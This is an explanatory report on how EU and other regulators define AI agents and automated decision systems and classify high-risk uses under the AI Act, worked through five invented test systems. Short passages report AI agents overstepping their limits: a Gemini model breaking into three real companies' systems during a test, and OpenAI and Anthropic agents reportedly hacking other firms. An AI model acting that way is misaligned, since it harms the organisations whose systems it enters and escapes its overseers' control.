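# Where regulators draw the line between automated decision systems and AI agents

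## Automated decision systems, AI agents and what a legal definition does

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people. Lenders use such systems to judge whether a customer will repay, employers to sort job applications, and welfare offices to work out who qualifies for a payment. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out several actions, such as calling software tools, with little human approval between them. Legislators wrote most of the rules on automated decisions before agents came into common use, and few laws define an agent. Whether a rule covers a particular agent therefore depends on wording written with other software in mind.

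When an employer uses software to help fill a vacancy, the law's definition of that software often determines whether applicants are entitled to a notice, a human review of the decision, or neither.

### From one output to a run of actions

A scoring system computes a result from a record and stops. A person or another program then acts on the result. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an algorithmic system has assessed the customer's creditworthiness. If the bank lets the system refuse the loan by itself, the decision becomes fully automated, but the system still produces one output per customer. An auditor can collect those outputs, compare them with what later happened, and check whether one group of customers fares worse than another.

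An AI agent works in a repeating cycle, which Darous (2026) describes in *Agentic AI*, an overview for the research lab of the French data protection authority. A user makes a request, and a language model breaks it into steps and picks a tool for the next one, such as a mail program or a calendar. The model issues a function call, a structured request that the tool carries out, and receives the result before choosing the next step. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five characteristics of such a system: it plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (for example, by sending an email or moving money) and adjusts its plan to the results. They treat the tool calls as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

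AI agents can also fail differently from automated decision systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. When Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, results in its own offices improved substantially, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. These trials date from 2025, and models have improved since. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the failure ran through the whole period of operation, rather than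 consisting of a single erroneous output or biased prediction. Rules that rely on testing a system one output at a time are poorly suited to failures of this kind.

### A difference of degree

Few products sit wholly at one end. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change in its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. The autonomy scale has six levels, from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. To illustrate efficacy, they contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. The same model could run both programs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also observes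 in its report on agentic AI that how "agentic" a model is can vary significantly with the tools around it. A firm can therefore make its product more agentic by connecting it to an email account, without changing the model.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, has a simpler scale that concentrates on the human. As the trade publication PPC Land reports from the OECD's February 2026 paper on agents, it has four levels:

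- no action autonomy: the system recommends, and only a person decides whether to act;
- low: the system proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves;
- medium: the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it;
- high: the system acts without human involvement.

The idea is older than the current wave of agents, since OECD (2021) material on classifying AI systems already used the same four grades.

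*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) rejects the sliding scale and argues that agency depends on a system's structure. On this view, a model that answers once has no agency, however advanced it is, while a smaller, older model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop of acting and observing and has permission to write to a database. The paper warns that regulators who reserve the term "agentic" for the top levels of autonomy create a safe harbour for systems at lower levels that already have the loop and the tools.

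The two views are easier to reconcile than they sound. Whether a product contains such a loop is close to a yes-or-no question that an engineer can check. How far the loop runs before a person approves something, and how much damage it can do in the process, are matters of degree. A legal definition based only on the loop would be fairly clear, but it would cover a harmless program that repeats a web search until it finds a train time. If the definition relied on autonomy instead, it would track the risk more closely, but the drafter would have to pick a threshold, with similar products on either side of it.

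### How official bodies describe agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of answers about the EU's AI law, gives the broadest current description of an AI agent. Under this description, an agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment and, based on that input, take actions that may interact with or affect the environment. The Commission says the line between agents and other AI is "blurry and still evolving", but considers that the Act's existing definitions cover agents.

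The OECD asks somewhat more of an agent. In its summary *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an agent senses and acts on its surroundings somewhat independently, pursues particular goals, using tools where needed, and adapts when its inputs or circumstances change. The full February 2026 paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, maps the features that recur in other people's definitions onto the OECD's older definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land, all 18 sources reviewed in the paper mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input.

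The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ties the term "AI agent" to generative AI. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that equips the model with tools for "discretionary actions". The request concerns only systems whose actions can leave "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

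The definitions differ in which systems they cover. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round furniture, which Darous counts among the older kinds of agent, fits the Commission's wording and arguably the OECD's. It lacks the generative model included in NIST's wording. A research assistant that searches the web and summarises what it finds issues function calls, which the Commission gives as an example of an action. It falls outside NIST's request if it can't change anything outside itself.

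The term "agentic AI" is also used inconsistently. The OECD generally reserves it for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods, while NIST uses it as another name for an agent system. Osmond and Jego object to a similar distinction by the European Data Protection Supervisor, arguing that a single model with tools already behaves agentically. Lawyers have long used "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of another, as an attorney does for a client, and software does not acquire that legal status because its maker calls it an agent.

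None of these descriptions is legally binding. The Commission calls its considerations preliminary, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims at voluntary guidelines. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI as of March 2026, though legislators have begun to propose some. According to an analysis of SB 1106, a 2026 bill, written for the California State Assembly, the state could regulate some tools too much and others too little without such a definition.

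### What a definition does in law

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides a law's scope into four parts: what the law regulates, whom, where and from when. The definition of the technology determines what the law regulates, and the other three parts depend on it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company becomes a provider by putting an AI system on the market and a deployer by using one in its work, so it has neither role for a product that is not an AI system. The dates also depend on the category of system. According to the Commission, transparency rules for AI systems that interact with people or generate content have applied since 2 August 2026, while the requirements for high-risk systems, which carry the heaviest duties, start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

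A definition also determines who has certain legal rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people certain rights when a decision about them is fully automated. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically denies someone a loan. The bank could let the customer call and have a human reconsider the decision. If a loan officer had decided the application instead, any such right would have to come from another rule.

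A legal definition imposes no obligations until another provision attaches a duty to the defined term. For example, the Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026) went to the governor as an act to define the term "artificial intelligence".

Schuett calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation for the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A good definition should also be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Schuett tested existing definitions of AI against these requirements and found them flexible but vague and far too broad. Schuett proposed that policymakers directly name the particular techniques, applications and capabilities that create risk.

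### Five features of a definition, and its exclusions

The oldest way to draw the line is by the technique used to build the software. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which Schuett quotes in a later version of the paper, covered software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex. Under such a definition, two programs can send the same refusal letter to the same person, but only one is covered because engineers built them differently. The technique can be checked, but the person who gets the letter has little reason to care which one was used.

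Other definitions depend on the kind of output, whether a score, a recommendation or a decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) uses a broad definition for research purposes. It covers processes that produce a decision, produce information on which a person bases one, or lead directly to some further action. Narrower definitions are harder to apply to agents, because a program can close an applicant's file, with the same effect as a low score, without displaying any score.

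Some rules contain a human involvement test, meaning that their coverage depends on how much a person contributes to the decision. The GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions is the best-known example, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that 20 of 41 policy documents prohibited or restricted decisions made by "solely" automated means. The word "solely" suits a process with one decision. With an agent, a person may set the goal, approve the tenth step and never see the other thirty, and it is unclear which of these moments the test should examine.

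The subject of a decision often matters more than the technology used to make it. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies to those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a decision on a pension payment. A shop's website that chooses which shoes to display first may fall outside the rule even if no human is involved, because the choice has too little effect on the shopper. This test works fairly well for agents, since refusing someone a pension has the same effect on them whether it took one calculation or fifty tool calls.

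The EU AI Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, so the seller has some influence over how its system is classified. A company that sells exam-grading software has stated a specific use, but one that sells a general assistant may not have. Osmond and Jego regard the reliance on a fixed purpose as a basic flaw for agents, because an agent generates intermediate steps that its developer did not program and could not foresee. A declared purpose still has a practical advantage because a regulator can read it before anything goes wrong.

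Besides these five features, many definitions list exclusions for systems that would otherwise qualify. Legislators commonly exempt everyday tools such as spreadsheets and spam filters. The documents on agents also make exclusions. NIST's request excludes chatbots not set up to act autonomously, and the ICO's report excludes chatbots without external tools, even though some sellers call them "AI agents". An exclusion written for a single tool is hard to apply to an agent that uses several tools, only some of which are exempt.

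### Five test systems

Five invented systems, all close to products that exist or that regulators expect, show how these features work in practice.

1. The résumé scorer ranks applicants for a recruiter.
2. The hiring agent receives a vacancy, searches for candidates, writes to them, books interviews and closes the files of those it drops. It shows no score.
3. The benefits rule engine refuses claims by fixed rules that staff wrote.
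4. The trading agent runs on a language model. It reads news and proposes orders with a price and a quantity, and a trader approves them with a click.
5. The general office agent has access to mail, files and a browser. Its maker sells it for any desk work, and one landlord uses it to shortlist tenants.

The résumé scorer and the hiring agent both deal with access to a job, but they differ in their output and in what they leave for a person to do. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that combine the two by screening and ranking applications, scheduling interviews through a calendar and drafting rejection emails.

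The benefits rule engine is not an agent, and under some definitions it is not AI either. It belongs in the set because a few lines of code can take away a claimant's income, and a definition based on technique may exclude the engine because that code is ordinary.

The trading agent is a borderline case under the working description of an agent. On the OECD's scale it has low action autonomy, since no order goes out until the trader clicks, but nobody can tell from the records whether the trader read carefully before clicking or clicked out of habit. It also makes no decisions about people, so it falls outside the usual idea of an automated decision system.

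The general office agent is a difficult case because customers may use it for purposes its maker doesn't advertise. If a landlord uses it to choose tenants, someone may lose the chance of a home because of a product whose sales material never mentions housing, and the maker may never learn of that use.

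## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose AI models inside many of them. Software that is neither falls outside the Act, regardless of how it affects people. *Article 3* defines an AI system in one long sentence, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements. The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and adopted the final text that July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

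### The seven elements

Under Article 3(1), an AI system:

1. runs on a machine;
2. operates with "varying levels of autonomy";
3. "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment";
4. has objectives, whether explicit or implicit;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs of kinds that include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions;
7. can, through those outputs, "influence physical or virtual environments".

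Several elements of the definition exclude almost nothing. Every program runs on a machine, and the Commission counts even biological systems as machines if they can compute. An objective can be a formula that the developer told the system to optimise, or a goal that an observer deduces from the system's behaviour. The Commission distinguishes both kinds of objective from the system's intended purpose. For example, an AI office assistant may have the objective of answering questions accurately, while its provider intends it for one department's paperwork.

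Adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning during use, is optional because the legislators wrote that a system "may" exhibit it. A model that doesn't change after training still qualifies. Nannini and colleagues read the clause as covering an agent's memory and its adjustments to feedback, but an agent without either would also meet the definition.

The definition requires autonomy, but the threshold is low. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, requires only "some degree of independence" from human involvement. The European Commission takes this to exclude systems that work solely under full manual control. Software that produces a result by itself is independent enough, even if a clerk typed in every figure. A system at the lowest level of the OECD's scale, which makes recommendations and leaves every action to a person, would therefore meet the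 requirement, as would an agent that runs for a week without supervision.

Whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". The Commission reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how developers built the system. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which even a pocket calculator might infer. The Commission accepts two families of technique: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. In machine learning, the system derives its method from data, as a spam filter does from emails that people have labelled. Logic- and knowledge-based systems, like the early programs for medical diagnosis, reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded. Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically execute rules "defined solely by natural persons", such as a mail filter that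 deletes every message containing a word its owner chose.

In practice, deciding whether a program can infer still requires asking how its developers made it, even though the final Act dropped the 2021 draft's annex of techniques and lawyers usually call the definition technology-neutral.

### Whether an agent's action is an output

The Commission describes the four outputs named in the definition. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones. Content is new material such as text or images. A recommendation suggests an action, a product or a possible decision, such as which candidate to hire, for a person to evaluate. A decision is a conclusion or choice that the system makes without human intervention.

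A recommendation can become a decision without any change to the software. The Commission says that if an employer automatically applies a system's recommendations, "they become decisions". An employer could do this by changing one setting, so that the system rejects the lowest-ranked applicants without anyone looking at the list.

The list of outputs does not include sending a message or paying a bill, and the guidelines do not discuss tool calls. An agent that pays a supplier's invoice still produces outputs that fit the list. Its language model generates a function call, which is text and so arguably content. If nobody has to approve the payment, the choice to pay is also a decision in the Commission's sense. The words "such as" before the list mean an output can qualify without exactly matching any of the four types.

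The seventh element, that a system's outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, removes most of the remaining doubt about whether agents are covered. The Commission explains that this element emphasises that AI systems are not passive, and that virtual environments include digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems. Mailboxes and payment systems easily fit that description. Nannini and colleagues go further and argue that the clause captures exactly what separates agents from models that only produce text, namely the ability to use tools to change things outside themselves.

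The clause in Article 3(1) about outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments" covers tool use, but it does not distinguish agents from other AI systems. A ranked list of job candidates also qualifies, because it can influence an environment through the recruiter who reads it. Article 3(1) therefore puts the list in the same category as a payment made by an agent. Any difference in how the law treats them has to come from another provision, such as the rules on high-risk uses.

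### What the guidelines exclude, and why critics object

The Commission describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition, or may do so, including some that can infer "in a narrow manner":

- **Basic data processing**, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month, a spreadsheet without AI functions, or a dashboard of sales by region.
- **Classical heuristics**, which are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The example is a chess program that looks ahead and rates positions by a preset formula.
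- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting a share price as its historical average, or tomorrow's temperature as last week's mean.
- **Some optimisation**, such as machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating the physics of clouds, or that allocates bandwidth on a satellite.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the techniques that the Commission accepts. Its list of logic- and knowledge-based approaches includes "search and optimisation methods", and it describes such systems as reasoning by sorting, searching and matching. The excluded chess program and database also do some of these things, since the program searches and the database sorts. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, but this warning does little to help a company classify its product. The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition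 of an "AI system"* that the guidelines did not give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for.

The dispute with the largest consequences is over logistic regression, the method behind many credit scores. It multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The statistician chooses this formula in advance and estimates the weights from past data. The guidelines exclude systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Many years of use is one sign that a system belongs in this group. For simple prediction, the Commission instead looks at performance and excludes a system if a basic statistical rule could do as well.

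Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, warned that an exclusion in the draft guidelines could free many systems from the duties for high-risk AI, though authorities and courts might not follow the guidelines. For example, the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the high-risk duties can apply to a scorecard only if it is an AI system.

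In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) call the Commission's explanation for excluding some systems confusing. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer inherently goes beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe the excluded systems as able to infer without going beyond it. The explanation is also about systems that speed up or approximate other methods, which has little to do with how a bank uses regression.

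To show where the line might fall, the researchers built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Each scorecard adds and subtracts points for facts such as income and earlier late payments to predict who will fall more than 90 days behind on a debt. An algorithm chose which variables to keep and where to divide them into bands for the first scorecard. The researchers made those choices by hand for the second and used logistic regression only to set the weights. The scorecards ranked borrowers about equally well, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

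Poretschkin and Naeven also grade systems from 0 to 4 by how far data shape the path from input to output. The first scorecard reaches level 3 because the algorithm constructed part of its logic from the data, which closely matches Recital 12. The second stays at level 1. It may fall outside the Act if the Commission meant to exclude ordinary regression, or inside it if fitting weights to data already counts as inference. Two scorecards of nearly equal accuracy could therefore each refuse an applicant credit, but only the first would clearly be an AI system under the Act.

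The reason for excluding old methods is to avoid covering a great deal of conventional software, which critics said the 2021 annex would do because it included general statistical methods. But a method's age and performance are poor guides to how a system affects people. Lenders have long used scorecards to decide who gets credit, so a long-established method can still have serious consequences. A crude forecast can also do more harm than a sophisticated one if an office uses it to refuse claims.

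The guidelines should probably be read narrowly, as excluding tools that speed up a calculation but not regression models that assess people. This reading fits the examples of clouds and satellites, and it preserves the point of listing credit scoring as high-risk. An earlier compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, classed logistic regression as machine learning. But the legislators dropped that wording from the final text, so the drafting history does not settle the matter.

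### Two layers: the model and the agent

Agents raise fewer doubts about inference, because most of them run on large language models. The European Commission's answer on AI agents says that they are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act", and that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover them. An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model. It will also typically be an AI system, because adding a component such as an interface turns a model into a system, and agents usually have some form of interface.

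The Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage". It says that the AI Office, its department for general-purpose AI, is watching developments and will consider strategies for the risks of agents if necessary. The Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. Nannini and colleagues agree that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). They think the Act deliberately omits a separate category for agents, because a functional definition does not need rewriting whenever the architecture changes.

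When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the regulator has to deal with both the model and the agent. The model's developer has duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI, and the agent's provider has duties that depend on how the agent is used. Article 3 calls a company that builds a model into its own system a "downstream provider", even if it made the model itself. If a start-up sells a recruitment agent that runs on a large laboratory's model, the start-up is responsible for the agent and the laboratory remains responsible for the model.

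Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. Its provider must publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Some models pose systemic risk, which arises from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the market. Their providers must also assess and reduce those risks, including a possible loss of control.

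Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high impact capabilities once training has used more than a set amount of computation, currently 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Recital 111* lists some of the criteria for the Commission's decision, including the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

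A product needs only minimal autonomy to count as an AI system, and more autonomy does not change its category. For a model below the computing threshold, however, greater autonomy could help trigger the heavier duties. The recital does not specify whose tools count, which matters because the company that builds the agent is often the one that connects the model to tools.

The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recent accidents have made this exclusion important. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar incidents. The Commission told Soares's publication that the systemic-risk duties apply throughout a model's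 life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that opinion is divided on whether the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer has not yet released. The Act is product legislation centred on placing products on the market, which may not have happened with a model still being tested. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) says that by October 2026 the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, while lawyers contested the Act's reach.

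### The five test systems

| Test system | Is it an AI system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé scorer | Usually | It qualifies if it learned from data, though plain regression is open to dispute |
| Hiring agent | Yes | Its emails are content, and closing a file without review is a decision |
| Benefits rule engine | Probably not | Staff wrote all of its rules |
| Trading agent | Yes | A proposed order is a recommendation, so the trader's click makes no difference |
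| General office agent | Yes | It runs on a general-purpose model and acts through mail, files and a browser |

Whether the résumé scorer falls under the Act can depend on how its weights were set, which an applicant never sees. If recruiters chose the weights themselves, say five points for a degree and three for each year of experience, the scorer would probably fall outside the Act. If the scorer learned its weights from the records of past hires, it could fall under the Act even if it produced the same ranking.

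The benefits rule engine probably falls outside the definition, because people wrote every rule and the engine only executes them. This result is the hardest to defend, since the engine refuses claims without human intervention, which matches the Commission's description of a decision. However, the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* confirm that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act.

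The second family of techniques makes this result probable rather than certain. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission includes expert systems in that family, which take rules that specialists have encoded and apply them to new situations. An engine that compares income with a fixed limit is ordinary software. One that combines hundreds of rules on residence, family and disability to reach conclusions its developers never spelled out begins to resemble an expert system, but the guidelines don't specify when it becomes one. Poretschkin and Naeven's levels don't resolve this, since they cover only systems that learn from data. The answer could also change if the office added a model trained on old cases to flag suspicious claims, because people would no longer have defined all the rules.

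Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision-making system under the Act, and the Sofia District Court sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice found a later request, in a dispute between the same parties, manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

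EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists another reference from the same Bulgarian court as pending. The reference concerns an expert witness who prepared a report using software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The court asks whether such software is a high-risk AI system. It treats automation and AI almost as alternatives, although Article 3(1) covers a program only if it uses AI.

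The Act's definitions cover both the general office agent and its underlying model. The model is a general-purpose AI model. The agent is an AI system and also a "general-purpose AI system", which means a system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes. The landlord's use of the agent to shortlist tenants does not change this, because the definition in Article 3(1) does not depend on what a system is for.

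The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the Act, and estimates the share at 85% in its answers to common questions. That estimate dates from the preparation of the original proposal, before agents built on language models were common, so it is weak evidence of how many agents will escape regulation.

The Act's bans, including those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, apply to the office agent from the start. If the agent writes to tenants, its maker must also design it so that tenants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, notes that the Commission's guidance on this duty gives agents as an example. The requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight apply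 only if the agent is high-risk.

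## How the EU AI Act decides which agents are high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, or because its purpose is on Annex III's list of sensitive uses. Neither criterion depends on whether the system is an agent. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties.

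The most detailed reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026 and still labelled a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably use it as their starting point.

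### Regulated products and listed uses

Under Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses and meets the legal definition of a medical device.

In July 2026 the EU's legislators narrowed what counts as a safety component. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not have a safety function. An agent that tunes a factory machine to save energy would therefore not have one merely because it runs inside a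 regulated product.

Annex III matters more for office software. It lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. In employment, for example, the uses include recruiting people, deciding on promotions and monitoring performance. Only listed uses count, although the Commission can amend the list under certain conditions. Financial trading is not on the list, so the trading agent is not high-risk.

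The benefits rule engine evaluates people's eligibility for public benefits, which is a listed use. It is not high-risk only because it is probably not an AI system. If the office added a trained model to flag suspicious claims, that model would be high-risk. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a system that flags sickness-benefit claims for investigation. It reasons that a flag can delay or suspend a payment even if an official makes the decision.

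Human involvement does not change whether a use is listed in Annex III, because a person's approval does not alter what the system is for. A hiring agent is still covered even if a recruiter confirms every rejection. This is a major difference from the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which applies only to fully automated ones. The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

### Four exceptions and the rule on profiling

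Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system intended for one of four kinds of task. The reasoning is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly.

| Exception | Example that qualifies | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
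| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding anomalies in a teacher's past grading | Proposing a new assessment with criteria inferred from old ones |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer references to the relevant law | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

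In two of the European Commission's examples, a small difference in what a chatbot does determines whether it is high-risk. A chatbot is exempt if it tells a benefits officer an applicant's age, because it only retrieves a fact, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's claim is high-risk, even though the officer remains responsible for the decision. A tool built on a language model could easily answer both kinds of question, so a provider that wants the exemption would have to restrict what the tool does as well as describe its purpose narrowly.

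The Commission also exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an officer who must still review the relevant information in them. This exemption is more debatable because it depends on the officer opening the reports. If the officer is too busy to do so, a summary that leaves out a symptom can change the outcome.

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which requires automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how well they will do a job is. The exceptions therefore do not cover the résumé scorer if it rates applicants' suitability from their personal histories, as such systems usually do. Profiling people other than the applicants also rules out the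 exceptions. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that checks for departures from past hiring patterns loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can later disagree and order corrections, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid its duties. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warned that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

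### Splitting a task into harmless steps

These exceptions are harder to apply to agents because agents divide a task into small steps. The Commission's list of exempt recruitment tools includes tools for organising CV information in a searchable database, for scheduling interviews and for sending acknowledgement emails. A hiring agent might do all three, and its provider could describe each step as clerical even if the steps together determined who got an interview. For example, one module might extract skills from CVs, another might retrieve the CVs that list the required skills, and a third might offer interview slots to the first twenty candidates retrieved.

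The European Commission tries to prevent this with a rule that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system. It explicitly extends the rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. A function keeps its exemption only if it is separable and does not feed into the decision.

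The hiring agent is therefore high-risk as a whole. Its first step alone would probably make it high-risk, since the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that searches professional sites and produces a shortlist. The lack of a visible score doesn't exempt the agent, because the Commission counts any analysis that affects an applicant's access to later stages as filtering, and that would include closing a file.

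The draft is less clear about the harmless parts of an agent. One paragraph keeps the exemption for separable functions, but another appears to deny it to anything that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the second paragraph would make an acknowledgement email high-risk if an agent sent it, but not if an ordinary mail program did. The final guidelines should remove this inconsistency, because the email affects nobody's chances either way.

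The rule also works best when one company designs the whole chain. An employer might buy a CV parser, a matching tool and a scheduler from three vendors, then let an office agent operate them in a combination no vendor intended. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) observes that a high-risk purpose may emerge only from the interaction of several systems, and that it is then unclear how to divide responsibility among their providers and the organisation that connected them.

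### What the maker of a general agent intends

Under Article 3(12), the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation determine a system's intended purpose. The Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately. On a plain reading, the maker of the general office agent could avoid high-risk status by never mentioning recruitment or credit.

The European Commission takes a stricter view. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. It says this applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The maker of the office agent sells it for any desk work, which includes ranking job applications. Under the draft, the agent could therefore be high-risk from the day it went on sale,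 before any customer had used it for hiring.

This reading closes a loophole that would otherwise protect providers who market their systems vaguely better than those who market them honestly. But a court might not accept it. The draft uses what is foreseeable to help establish what the provider intended, although the Act defines the two separately. The reading could also make a large share of general assistants high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the category as limited.

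The Commission says a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding a use in its terms if its examples or marketing promote that use. An agent whose terms forbid recruitment is still high-risk if a demonstration video shows it ranking CVs. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of general agent platforms to restrict high-risk uses technically as well as by contract, or to design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger.

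### When a customer becomes the provider

If the maker has clearly and consistently excluded high-risk uses, responsibility can pass to a customer who ignores the exclusion. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. This includes a customer who repurposes a general-purpose system without altering any code. Schnurr gives the example of a company that connects a general chat system to a prompt template and uses it to produce ranked shortlists of applicants.

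An employer that formally assigned the office agent to shortlisting would be in the same position. It would have to carry out a conformity assessment, checking a product it did not build against the Act's requirements. The original maker normally has to help a new provider with information and technical access, but Article 25(2) removes that duty if the maker clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Under such a ban, the employer would have to do the assessment without any right to that help.

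It is uncertain how far a maker is protected by its ban on high-risk uses. Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of components and tools for high-risk systems to agree in writing to provide the information and assistance needed for compliance. Schnurr notes that this duty has no matching waiver, so the maker might still have to cooperate.

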